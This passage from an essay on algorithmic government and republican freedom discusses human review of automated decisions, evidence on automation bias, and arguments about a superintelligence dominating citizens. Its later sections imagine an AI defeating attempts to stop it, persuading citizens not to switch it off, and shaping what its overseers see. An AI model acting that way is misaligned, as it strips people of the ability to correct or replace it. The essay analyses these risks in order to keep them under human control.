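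The choice of default thus matters more here than the quality of the explanation, but it also affects the explanation, because an official who has to find evidence before stopping a payment will have something definite to tell the recipient. The official might write that an employer reported paying the recipient 900 euros in March, that the recipient had declared no earnings, and that a named section of the statute makes the recipient ineligible at that income. The recipient can reply that the employer confused her with her sister, and enclose her bank statement.

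Other explanations of the same flag would help her less. A score of 0.93 gives her nothing to dispute. A ranking of the most important variables describes how the model scores people in general, which might interest a researcher. A counterfactual about her March earnings would alert her to the error, while one about her house moves might give a lawyer grounds to attack the model. The source code and error rates are most useful to an organisation such as Civio or a parliamentary committee, which can challenge the system on behalf of the thousands who never appealed.

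## Does it matter that a human being decides?

When an official must find evidence before stopping a benefit, the recipient has something to dispute. Many people also want a human being to have made the decision. Sparks and Jayaram share this feeling, even though they recommend automation. They suspect that anyone who imagines a machine sending them to prison will feel uneasy, even if the sentence is perfectly just. They think republicans struggle to explain this unease because republicans concentrate on removing bad relationships and say little about which good ones a free society needs. They look for an explanation in role-reversibility, the idea that the person judging and the person being judged can change places.

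### Changing places

Aristotle described democracy as ruling and being ruled in turn. In its oldest form, role-reversibility requires people who make or apply the law to live under it themselves. A legislator who may have to pay a fine next year has a reason to keep fines moderate. Although a program has no such reason, its designers may. The engineers who write tax software have their own tax calculated by it, so automating the tax office leaves this safeguard roughly unchanged. The safeguard was always weak in benefits offices because, as Sparks and Jayaram point out, judges and administrators often hold their posts for long periods and decide about people much less fortunate than themselves. A well-paid manager who will never have to claim a benefit can be strict about missed appointments without any risk to herself.

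A second form requires only that the two people *could* have stood in each other's place. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that this possibility gives judgment a "there but for the grace of god" quality. They add, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In their main example, the criminal jury, a juror knows that she might have been the one on trial, with the defendant on the jury. Both can then see the verdict as a constraint that a community of equals has placed on itself, which happens to fall on the defendant this time.

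Sparks and Jayaram reply by imagining a society that picks some children at random to be rulers for life, with wide discretion in interpreting the law. Rulers and ruled could have had each other's roles, yet hardly anyone would call the rulers' decisions an outcome of democracy. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that reversibility comes in degrees and that this society has little of it. But few public offices apart from the jury have much more. A judge appointed for life is closer to the imagined rulers than to a juror. Pettit would also say that the rulers dominate everyone else, because the fact that others could have been picked does not check the rulers' power.

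Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, questions whether the ideal of role-reversibility would still apply if machines judged. He argues that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a legal system with AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if its purpose is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves, a human judge may need to feel at risk of bearing those burdens, but a program has no interests to protect. That reply works for the program, but the people who set its thresholds can still exempt themselves.

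In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect the ideal with mercy. They argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. People find it easier to be merciful when they can imagine themselves as defendants. A programmer could write a rule that shortens the sentences of defendants with sick children, but defendants who met the condition would then be entitled to the shorter sentence, and mercy usually means giving people more leniency than they are entitled to. Republicans have reason to be wary of mercy for the same reason, since a kindly master's slaves also depend on it. Mercy is safest with a jury, because jurors decide one case together and go home, so nobody can spend years trying to stay in their favour.

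### Somebody to blame

Sparks and Jayaram prefer a third form, in which the citizen judges the official in return, without either having to take the other's job. The official assesses the claimant, and the claimant can criticise or blame the official for how she made the assessment.

Sparks and Jayaram separate ordinary criticism from what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, which respond to the goodwill or ill will another person shows. People can criticise a program, as they might a badly designed bridge, but it makes no sense to resent either. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that something valuable is lost when a program replaces an official. A claimant is vulnerable to an official, but an official who can feel her reproach is also vulnerable to her, and by reproaching the official she helps negotiate how the law will apply to her. On this view, people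 may achieve non-domination either by escaping vulnerability or by making it mutual.

Two comparisons support the suggestion. In a caste system, members of the lower castes are not allowed to blame their superiors, and this prohibition is itself part of their inferiority. Something essential also seems to be missing from a marriage in which the partners have equal influence, can contest decisions and give each other acceptable reasons, but would never resent each other or care about each other's resentment. Sparks and Jayaram admit, however, that mutual blame has existed in many marriages alongside extreme domination. They are also unsure whether a democracy needs blame or could manage with criticism, since "society, after all, isn't like a marriage".

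Their doubts seem justified if blame is supposed to act as a check. Nora can reproach Torvald, and the reproach may wound him, but she still needs his permission. Officials differ in how much they mind blame, and a thick-skinned one can ignore it. Claimants also differ in their ability to shame an official. An articulate claimant from the same background as the caseworker will probably do better than a frightened one who speaks through an interpreter, so this influence falls well short of the equal control that Pettit requires. Blame more plausibly matters as a sign of equal standing, like the right to address a minister without bowing.

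Not every human official can reasonably be blamed either. Sparks and Jayaram mention the low-level bureaucrat who only follows rules that leave her no choice. A claimant who realises this can still complain, but has no reason to resent the bureaucrat. The Dutch clerks who typed students' forms into a computer were in this position. Blaming an official therefore requires that the official have discretion, which Sparks and Jayaram want to remove. If a state gives every claimant an official whom it makes sense to resent, it must also give that official some power over the claimant.

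### Rule by nobody

In *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as an intricate system of bureaus in which no one can be held responsible, and called it "rule by Nobody". In a fully developed bureaucracy, she wrote, "there is nobody left with whom one could argue". She expected this to make violence more attractive, since people with grievances would have nowhere to take them. *Rule by Nobody*, an essay by Adam Clair in Real Life, extends the description to algorithms, which nobody can shame or persuade.

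Arendt was describing offices full of people, so she gives no reason to think that returning decisions to human officials would help. Her phrase can also mislead, because in most automated systems somebody does rule, such as the manager who sets the threshold, but claimants cannot find that person. The same essay cites the sociologist Max Weber's account of why bureaucracies are so useful to whoever controls them. They work the same way regardless of who fills each post, so anyone who seizes the top offices can direct the whole bureaucracy.

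*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) uses three of Arendt's ideas to draw a deeper contrast between human and automated decisions, one that would remain even if programs were unbiased. *Plurality* means that people meet in politics as distinct individuals and equals. *Natality* is their capacity to begin something new. *Judgment* means assessing a particular case while imagining how others would see it. All three are involved when people exchange arguments as equals and decide together, and the article raises the concern that automation will leave fewer occasions for this. For example, staff at a meeting can propose that their office stop refusing people for a particular reason, which a model trained on past refusals cannot do.

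However, caseworkers seldom meet claimants as equals or invite them to share in the decision. The argument is therefore stronger against automating juries, councils and legislatures than against automating casework in a benefits office. This fits the article's purpose of helping to work out where algorithms belong.

In a related argument, Dorfman and Harel (2024) hold in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* that officials act in the name of all citizens, and that the legitimacy of their decisions depends on who makes them and how, as well as on how good they are. If AI makes those decisions, citizens become more distant from them and are no longer their authors. A decision counts as made in the public's name only if it is transparent and people can take part in making it and challenge it. Dorfman and Harel think AI often fails to meet these conditions, for structural reasons that better engineering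 will not remove.

None of the conditions requires a human to decide. A judge appointed for life who decides in private and gives no reasons fails them all. Portugal's automatic electricity discount meets them fairly well, because parliament enacted the eligibility rules and a household can challenge a refusal in court. The structural objection is more persuasive against a statistical model, which applies a rule that nobody wrote and therefore nobody debated. But Dorfman and Harel also think that it matters which agent decides, and this could rule out even the Portuguese program. A defender would answer that the program is a tool, like a calculator, and that the official who uses it still acts in citizens' name. This answer is plausible as long as the official could have decided otherwise.

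The case for having a human being decide is probably strongest in criminal sentencing. *Justice by Algorithm* argues that condemning the offender is a valuable part of a sentence, and that algorithms threaten this value even when they only advise. It would allow them only under "meaningful public control". A fixed fine from a speed camera carries little condemnation, but ten years in prison is supposed to express a community's judgment of what someone did. One could object that parliament has already condemned the act by making it a crime, so the judge need only set the length of the sentence. Many victims and defendants would find that hard to accept, since they expect someone to have considered the particular crime.

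### What European law expects of an overseer

All these arguments assume that the person who signs a decision has really made it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to ensure something like this for high-risk systems by requiring their makers to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as the circumstances require, an overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

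A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The EU has postponed these duties, among others.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of human overseer. A person *in* the loop approves each decision, one *on* the loop watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and one *over* the loop sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall results. Someone over the loop can supervise far more decisions but notices harm to individuals late. She might see that refusals had risen to 12 per cent without knowing that they now included 300 seasonal workers.

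A law can require that an overseer be able to reverse an output, but it takes experiments to find out whether she does so at the right times.

### Do people simply follow the score?

The most direct test so far is the first randomised field trial of risk scores with real judges, which Ben-Michael and colleagues ran in an American court and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review in *Man and Machine*. In some of the 1,891 cases, the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on nine factors. In the others, the judge decided without it. Judges who received the recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time, but they made mistakes just as often as judges without it. This was true both of harshness towards people who would not have reoffended and of leniency towards people who did. The result held for men and women and across racial groups.

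The 70 per cent includes every case in which the judge would have made the same decision without the recommendation, so it does not show how often judges deferred. If judges who never saw the recommendation would have matched it in 65 cases out of 100, it may have changed only about five decisions. The unchanged error rates do not prove that judges ignored the score, because it could have improved some decisions and worsened as many others.

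Weaker studies suggest larger effects. Viljoen and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration fell by 37 per cent after courts adopted such tools. If half of all defendants had gone to jail before, about 39 per cent would afterwards. But they rated the evidence as weak, and more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that the influence of a sentencing recommendation declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available studies do not show judges relying too much on algorithms, and that this should calm fears of automation bias.

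*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* had reached a gloomier view in 2021. It cited numerous studies from many fields in which even experts examined a case less carefully once a machine had given an answer. But it also reported that judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice, typically with worse results. The two reviews therefore agree that judges resist such advice, and disagree mainly about how worrying the evidence from other fields is.

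However, judges have high status and hear from both sides, and their superiors cannot easily punish them for disagreeing with a score. A junior employee in a benefits office has few of these advantages, so we can infer little about her independence from evidence that judges keep theirs.

Experience seems to reduce mistakes, though perhaps only of one kind. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the American military academy. The public followed incorrect algorithmic advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. But both groups were more likely to reject correct advice, an error called algorithm aversion, than to accept incorrect advice, and the cadets' background did not appear to protect them from algorithm aversion. An office that trained its staff only to distrust algorithms might therefore lead them to accept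 less incorrect advice but reject more correct advice.

Language models may be harder to supervise than risk scores because they can generate arguments for their answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged questions with help from an AI system they knew was usually, but not always, right. In one, participants became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, would explain this. The participants were not officials, and a caseworker with a claimant's payslips in front of her has better evidence than a web search. But if she reads the model's draft refusal first, she may read the payslips looking for a reason to sign it.

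### When reviewers make things worse

A reviewer who overrules a model reduces errors only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Suppose a model gets 95 of every 100 claims right. A conscientious reviewer catches three of the five mistakes, but she also reverses four of the 95 correct decisions, so the office ends up with six mistakes instead of five. The three people she helped have good reason to be grateful, but four others are worse off or have received money they were not entitled to.

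Real reviewers differ widely in this skill. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on pretrial release. The judges who did better than the algorithm were much less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although such an address predicted little about misconduct. With so few judges, this only suggests that a human reviewer helps when she both has further information and knows which parts matter.

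Overrides can also be discriminatory. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from the recommendation varied with defendants' age, marital status, employment and race. Of these, only race was associated with longer sentences, which black defendants received. But judges sometimes make better decisions than the tool. In the randomised trial, following the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did.

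A subtler danger is that reviewers may accept advice about some groups more readily than about others. Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and tested for it in the Netherlands by giving people a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. In the first experiment, 605 participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who made the same prediction. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and its 904 participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

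The third experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits affair, found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the affair had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it, because both the participants and the timing had changed. If this explanation is right, the improvement may fade as people forget the affair.

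Selective adherence could defeat the purpose of human review even when the software treats groups alike. Suppose a model wrongly flags ten people from a minority and ten from the majority. Reviewers dismiss eight of the flags against the majority but only four of those against the minority, so two innocent people from the majority and six from the minority face an investigation. An auditor who tested only the model would miss this disparity because the reviewers introduced it.

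The best evidence that front-line staff can catch a machine's errors comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which studied the call screeners who use the Allegheny child welfare tool. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool in those cases, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had not discovered the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records and could tell when a score did not fit them.

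### A check or a scapegoat

Unlike many reviewers, the screeners had something to compare the score with. The Dutch officials who received childcare applications with high risk scores did not know why the scores were high. A reviewer in that position can check whether the file contains anything suspicious, but she cannot check the score. To do that, she needs evidence from outside the system, and she has to know what mistakes it tends to make.

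She also needs time. With 180 files to review in a six-hour day, she has two minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read a bank statement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely more on automated advice. Her authority matters too, because a reviewer who can release a payment herself is a stronger check than one who can only recommend that somebody reconsider.

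Penalties for overriding the model are easier to overlook. Suppose a manager counts every override as a departure from the standard and asks for a written explanation, while agreement takes one click. If the reviewer overrides a refusal and the claimant turns out to be cheating, she is blamed. If she approves a wrongful refusal, the model is blamed, and the claimant may never appeal. Even a brave reviewer would learn to agree with the model. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people examine decisions more thoroughly and use more information when they feel accountable for them. But accountability would make this reviewer more careful only about paying people. To act as a check on the model, she would have to answer for wrongful refusals too.

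No override rate proves that these conditions hold. If a reviewer never disagrees with the model, she may have stopped reading, or the model may have been right every time. If she disagrees with a third of its decisions, she may be catching mistakes or following her prejudices. The only way to find out is to examine the cases independently.

Where the conditions are not met, the reviewer mainly serves to take the blame. Her signature lets the agency say that a person decided, and when a refusal proves wrong, the manager and the vendor can hold her responsible. The claimant now has somebody to resent, as Sparks and Jayaram wanted, but that person is an employee who had no more power to change the outcome than the clerk who only follows rules. The people who set the threshold and the pace of work never hear of the claimant's resentment.

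AI agents make such arrangements more likely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the usual models of oversight were designed for software that gives a person a single output, whereas supervising an agent requires a record of its actions. Suppose a reviewer must approve each suspension proposed by the imagined agent in the benefits office. The agent chooses what goes into the file she sees. If it wrote to an old address, the file may show only that the claimant did not reply.

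In *Beyond the Human in the Loop*, Perl argues that a human reviewer is not enough to protect fundamental rights, and proposes an adapted form of due process, the legal rules that entitle people to a fair procedure. A hearing before the suspension would help the reviewer as well as the claimant, because the claimant could tell the reviewer about the old address.

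## Would a capable and well-meaning AI ruler still dominate citizens?

Hearings and human reviewers protect people from software that makes mistakes. Suppose an AI system governed a country more competently than any minister, rarely made mistakes and aimed to benefit its citizens. A follower of Isaiah Berlin might have little to complain about, but a republican would ask whether anyone could stop the system.

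### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that once computers had control, "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, asks how lucky that would be. He imagines a superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses people in almost every kind of thinking, whose makers have succeeded in making it care about human welfare. His argument has five steps:

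1. People are free only if no other agent has unchecked power to interfere in their choices.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices and defeat any attempt to stop it.
3. If it were friendly, it would not want to use this power against people's interests, but it would still have the power.
4. A friendly superintelligence would therefore have unchecked power over people.
5. So people would be unfree under it, however well it treated them.

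Sparrow compares people in this position to well-kept pets, which can roam the house only because their owner allows it. He expects people would try to please the machine, as dogs please their owners, in case it turned against them. He has no settled view on how likely a superintelligence is, but thinks anyone who considers it a real risk should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

The argument depends on the machine's power and only indirectly on its intelligence. Even a mediocre AI would dominate everyone if it commanded the police and nobody could remove it. A brilliant AI would not dominate anyone by drafting budgets for parliament to accept or reject. Sparrow assumes, following the literature on superintelligence, that an extremely intelligent machine would gain such power because it could outwit anyone who tried to limit it. Someone who doubts this can accept his theory of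 freedom and still reject his conclusion.

Sparrow sees some merit in the suggestion that a friendly AI could avoid dominating citizens by asking what they want, listening to their debates and carrying out their decisions, but he thinks this is not enough. He holds that power has to be "hostage to reason". A government must justify what it does in terms that citizens accept, and they must be able to stop it if they are not convinced, ultimately by overthrowing it. A machine that listened to everyone would meet the demand for justification, but it could stop listening at any time.

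### Alignment and control

AI researchers call a system *aligned* if its goals match those of the people it serves. People *control* a system if they can change what it does when they disagree with it. A system can have either property without the other. Citizens control a clumsy tax program if parliament can rewrite it within a week, even if it serves them badly until then. A kindly slave master may want exactly what his slaves want, but they cannot change what he does if they disagree with him.

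An AI whose only goal was to do whatever citizens decided would be harder to classify. If they voted for higher pensions, it would raise them, and if they later voted to spend the money on schools, it would do that instead. Their votes would determine what happened, but they might still be like a passenger whose taxi driver takes her wherever she asks but is the only one who can unlock the doors. She gets where she wants to go because he is willing to take her there. She lacks what Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, calls "antipower", Pettit's word for a power of her own over whoever has power over her. Hamilton is writing about advertising and social media algorithms, but the passenger needs antipower for the same reason their users do.

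Even people who care only about results have a reason to want control over an AI system, because its engineers may be wrong about its goals and somebody has to be able to correct the mistake. Republican theorists would want control even if the engineers were certainly right, because a system's good goals do not make citizens free, just as a master's kindness does not make his slaves free.

### Luck's comparison with God

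In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and asks whether that would be so bad. He compares it with an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. Such a God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal, so if Sparrow's reasons are sound, people should hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks that people who would like God to exist can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the premise that people should want to be completely free.

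Luck supports this with a story about a future in which humanity, with the help of a superintelligence, becomes decadent and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten its luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests would not prevent the attack, whereas one that could would step in, and Luck thinks the second outcome is plainly better. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as is compatible with having a ruler who interferes only when it is right to do so. He cites as a precedent the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument that parents could not give children the care and intimacy they need without some power to dominate them.

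The precedent does not carry over well to adults. Children grow up, and until they do, a court can remove them from parents who abuse their power. Luck grants that dominating children may be permissible because they are vulnerable in ways that adults are not.

A God who is good by definition cannot turn out to be cruel, but an AI could, because its goodness depends on whether its engineers succeeded. If they failed, people without power over it could do nothing. Someone can therefore hope that God exists and still oppose building a machine with similar powers. Luck points out that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain a republic. But Pettit's worry was that ordinary people might fail to maintain its safeguards, which does not justify giving a machine power over them.

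The story about the aliens is harder to answer. Republicans accept interference that stops one group from dominating another, provided that somebody checks whoever interferes. For example, a country can let judges forbid a massacre and let voters choose the legislators who appoint the judges. In Luck's story, however, the voters want the massacre and would overrule the AI if they could. Humanity therefore cannot fully control the AI and also be sure that the AI will restrain humanity. A republican could say that the aliens should share control, since they are subject to the same power, but this does not help them if they have never heard of Earth.

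Luck does not recommend building such a machine, and he is not confident that a friendly AI would be the kind of agent that can dominate anyone. He and Sparrow agree that people would lose freedom under it, but disagree about how heavily to weigh that loss against everything else the machine might do.

### A ruler that cannot do harm

Sparrow allows that people could remain free alongside a superintelligence that was *unable* to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. It would not be enough that the machine merely happened never to want to harm them, since it could still do so if it wanted to.

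Sparrow doubts that this solution is possible. He is unsure whether something with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody denies that they are agents. Sparrow also doubts that engineers could impose permanent limits on a machine much cleverer than they are. If they could, they would make its errors permanent too, because the machine would keep its original idea of people's interests after that idea no longer fit them.

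If the limits did hold, whether the machine dominated citizens would depend on which of Pettit's definitions is used. In his 1997 book, power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A machine that had to track those interests would not hold arbitrary power. In his 2012 book, he objects to interference that the person affected does not control. By that standard, the same machine would dominate people if it served them under a rule they could not change.

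The later definition is more convincing for a ruler meant to last, because circumstances change. Suppose engineers build an AI that must pay every pensioner exactly 1,000 euros a month, and nobody can alter the amount. The AI cannot arbitrarily cut the payments. But if prices rise by 3 per cent a year, they double in about 24 years, and the pension then buys half as much. Nobody can raise it to compensate. The engineers, even long after their deaths, have more influence over pensions than any living voter.

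A constraint that nobody can revise limits a ruler, but it is not a check, because a check is something that somebody can use. Such a constraint may still protect a check. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, so voters keep the power to change most other laws and replace the politicians who make them. Engineers could similarly build an AI that can never obstruct its own correction or replacement, and leave all its other goals open to revision. Living citizens would then keep power, provided the AI stayed within the constraint.

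### A ruler that people can switch off

If citizens can switch an AI ruler off, they have a version of Sparrow's ultimate check. Its value depends partly on who can use it. If only the prime minister can, the AI is the prime minister's instrument, and citizens' freedom depends on how well they can check the prime minister.

The cost of using the switch matters just as much. Suppose a shutdown would halt taxes and benefits for weeks and cost the country 600 million euros. If the AI closes a district's only hospital, doing as much harm as a loss of 20 million euros, nobody will shut down the government over it. The AI can therefore do more or less as it likes wherever less than 600 million euros is at stake. If a rival system could take over overnight for 5 million, voters could threaten to replace the AI at a cost lower than the harm from the closure, though people in other districts might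 not care enough to follow through. Residents would be better protected if they could also have a court reverse the closure while the rest of the system kept running.

Threats of removal may also have less effect on a machine. A politician who wants to stay in office has a reason to reopen the hospital before voters punish her. Engineers might design an AI to be indifferent to shutdown so that it would not resist, but then the threat of removal would give it no reason to reopen the hospital. Citizens would have to instruct it to do so or actually replace it.

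An AI could care about staying in power without being selfish. If it sincerely believed that people would suffer without it, it would have a benevolent reason to talk them out of removing it, and it might supply most of the information they used to decide. Citizens could then keep a working off switch for decades and never learn that they had reason to use it.

### Why rulers need people

Governments might escape their citizens' control long before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the state as AI gradually replaces human workers, without any sudden seizure of power. They think aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

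Kulveit and colleagues argue that states stay responsive partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. A government that depends on skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to run its security services, and they can refuse orders or let others overthrow the government. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, as evidence of what happens when a state needs its people less. These states can keep elites and the army loyal by distributing wealth, and their citizens, who pay little tax, take less part in politics.

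AI could make states less dependent on their citizens. If AI systems did most of the work in an economy, governments would get more of their revenue from the profits of those systems and less from citizens' wages. If AI ran much of the police and army, rulers would have less to fear from the people who used to serve in them. If AI drafted and interpreted the law, people might no longer understand it well enough to use it. Elections would continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment, and they expect that it could look like success, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. In *absolute* disempowerment, people would lose even their basic freedoms.

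The comparison with oil is suggestive but inconclusive. Norway has earned a great deal from oil for decades and remains a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. Established institutions may therefore survive when a state needs less of its citizens' money, although Norway still needs people to staff its ministries and army. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is open to doubt because a society with a decaying economy and institutions might be unable to keep building better machines.

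People who can refuse matter most when a leader tries to break the law. Suppose a president who has lost an election needs 500 officials to help him stay in power, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing the plan. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. If AI agents do the officials' work and he needs only five engineers, that chance rises to about 95 per cent.

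Fear and loyalty spread through an office, so officials do not decide independently, and 500 of them are a weaker safeguard than the calculation implies. Robodebt and the Dutch rule on childcare benefits lasted for years with officials' cooperation. People tend to follow orders that look lawful. Officials are more likely to resist an open seizure of power than a cruel regulation, so claimants cannot count on them for everyday protection.

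The formal checks that claimants rely on need people to cooperate. A tribunal that orders an agency to restore a payment has no staff to restore it, so it relies on officials to obey the ruling even if their minister would prefer them not to. If AI agents run the payments and take instructions only from the minister, the minister can defy the tribunal by leaving those instructions unchanged.

### AI for courts and claimants

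AI can also strengthen the people who check governments. A parliamentary committee with three researchers could use AI agents to search 100,000 departmental emails for legal warnings that officials had ignored. Auditors could use them to look for signs that officials were steering contracts to their friends. An AI advocate could explain the law to a claimant, write her appeal and find others harmed by the same rule.

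The benefit could be large because so few people appeal. In the earlier example of a fraud model, only one in ten of the 4,900 people wrongly flagged appealed. If AI advocates raised that share to four in five, and every appeal succeeded, the number left without a remedy would fall from 4,410 to 980.

But the guilty would have advocates too. If four in five of the 6,100 people flagged appealed, the tribunal would have to hear 4,880 cases, and would need many more judges or face pressure to automate its own decisions. The office could use software to contest appeals as fast as claimants' software wrote them. A claimant would also depend on whoever supplied her advocate, and a supplier that had also sold the office its fraud model would have little reason to help her defeat it. Above all, advocates only help people use checks that already exist, so even a flawless appeal would achieve nothing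 if the tribunal could not bind the office.

Engineers could try to build agents that refuse unlawful orders, as the officials they replace might have done, but somebody would have to decide which orders were unlawful. If the developer decided, a private company could veto the decisions of an elected government. Courts would be a better choice, but the agents would then have to follow a court's ruling over a minister's instruction, even though the minister's own department might configure them.

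Some kinds of political influence also lose part of their value when software exercises them for someone. A software agent might put a claimant's case to a public meeting more clearly than she could, but she would not have taken part, and her neighbours would not have had to face her when they disagreed.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania is probably the best-known case of a government presenting an AI system as one of its rulers. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an avatar that was to choose the government's suppliers, would join his government. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that ministries would lose the power to choose the winners of tenders only gradually. Before the announcement, Diella was a voice assistant on the government's e-Albania website, where it helped issue 36,600 digital documents, according to official figures. McCarthy Tétrault's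 *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025) notes that a state agency developed it with Microsoft.

Rama's case for Diella resembles Sparks and Jayaram's case for automation. Τα Νέα's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports his argument that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and does not fear reprisals, and that fair dealing is hard in "a country of cousins". Kulveit and colleagues list similar qualities among the reasons governments will want AI officials, who would not take bribes, build up power of their own or defy their superiors out of conviction, but who may also never refuse an unlawful order.

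Diella never legally became a minister. According to DW, the president's decree on the new cabinet left it out and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down this part of the appointment decrees. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the judges described Diella as an AI platform without legal personality that helps to process data, particularly in public procurement. They held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that whoever legally holds a power remains responsible for any use of AI in exercising it.

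The ruling does not settle whether the arrangement is constitutional. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* explains that the court rejected the request because it had no jurisdiction on the grounds the opposition had chosen. According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional. By then, Rama's account of Diella had become more modest. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every public decision must rest on a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can answer for it.

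Diella could be a ruling algorithm in practice if officials routinely accepted its assessments of bids. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that Diella will not handle procurement alone. But Georg Neumann of the Open Contracting Partnership, which campaigns for openness in public contracts, complained of "very little transparency around what exactly the AI is presenting", according to DESIblitz. If its assessments did decide tenders, Rama's remark about friends and coffee would apply to the program but not to the people who chose its criteria and data. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, warned that putting such software in charge of procurement could allow corruption on a new scale.

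Albania also illustrates how AI could strengthen a legislature unevenly. In October 2025 Rama announced 83 more AI assistants, one for each member of parliament from his own Socialist Party. Good assistants would help those members scrutinise the government if they wished to, but the opposition usually has a stronger motive to do so and would have to find its own assistants.

The Constitutional Court requires any public body that uses AI to have a clear legal basis, human oversight and the ability to suspend a system if somebody may have manipulated its data (Radio Nacional, *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*, 2026). Suspending Diella should be easy while it only prepares information for officials, but harder if the ministries stop employing people who know how to judge a tender.

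## How should institutions that use ruling algorithms be designed?

The conditions that Albania's Constitutional Court set for public bodies that use AI leave many smaller choices to officials. Officials make these choices from the time a law permits a program until an agency retires it, and almost any of them can leave somebody with unchecked power over the people the program affects. The invented benefits office, which pays 100,000 people, is a convenient test case. It wants to use its fraud model on them and has to decide what to put in place before it does.

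### Permission to automate

A public office should need a law that permits it to automate a given type of decision. Otherwise its director could transfer power from caseworkers to whoever sets the algorithm's threshold, without anyone outside the office having a chance to object. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgement. Under this rule, an office could automate a fee that depends on the size of a house, but not a decision about whether someone has suffered undue hardship.

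Such laws take up parliamentary time and delay useful systems as well as harmful ones. They also fail if the permission they give is too broad. Australia's social security legislation has long allowed the head of the department to use computer programs for any decision she could make herself, and it treats the program's decisions as hers. Parliament then has no occasion to examine how a particular program works, and Robodebt needed that scrutiny. The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and the Australian government began consulting on one in November 2024.

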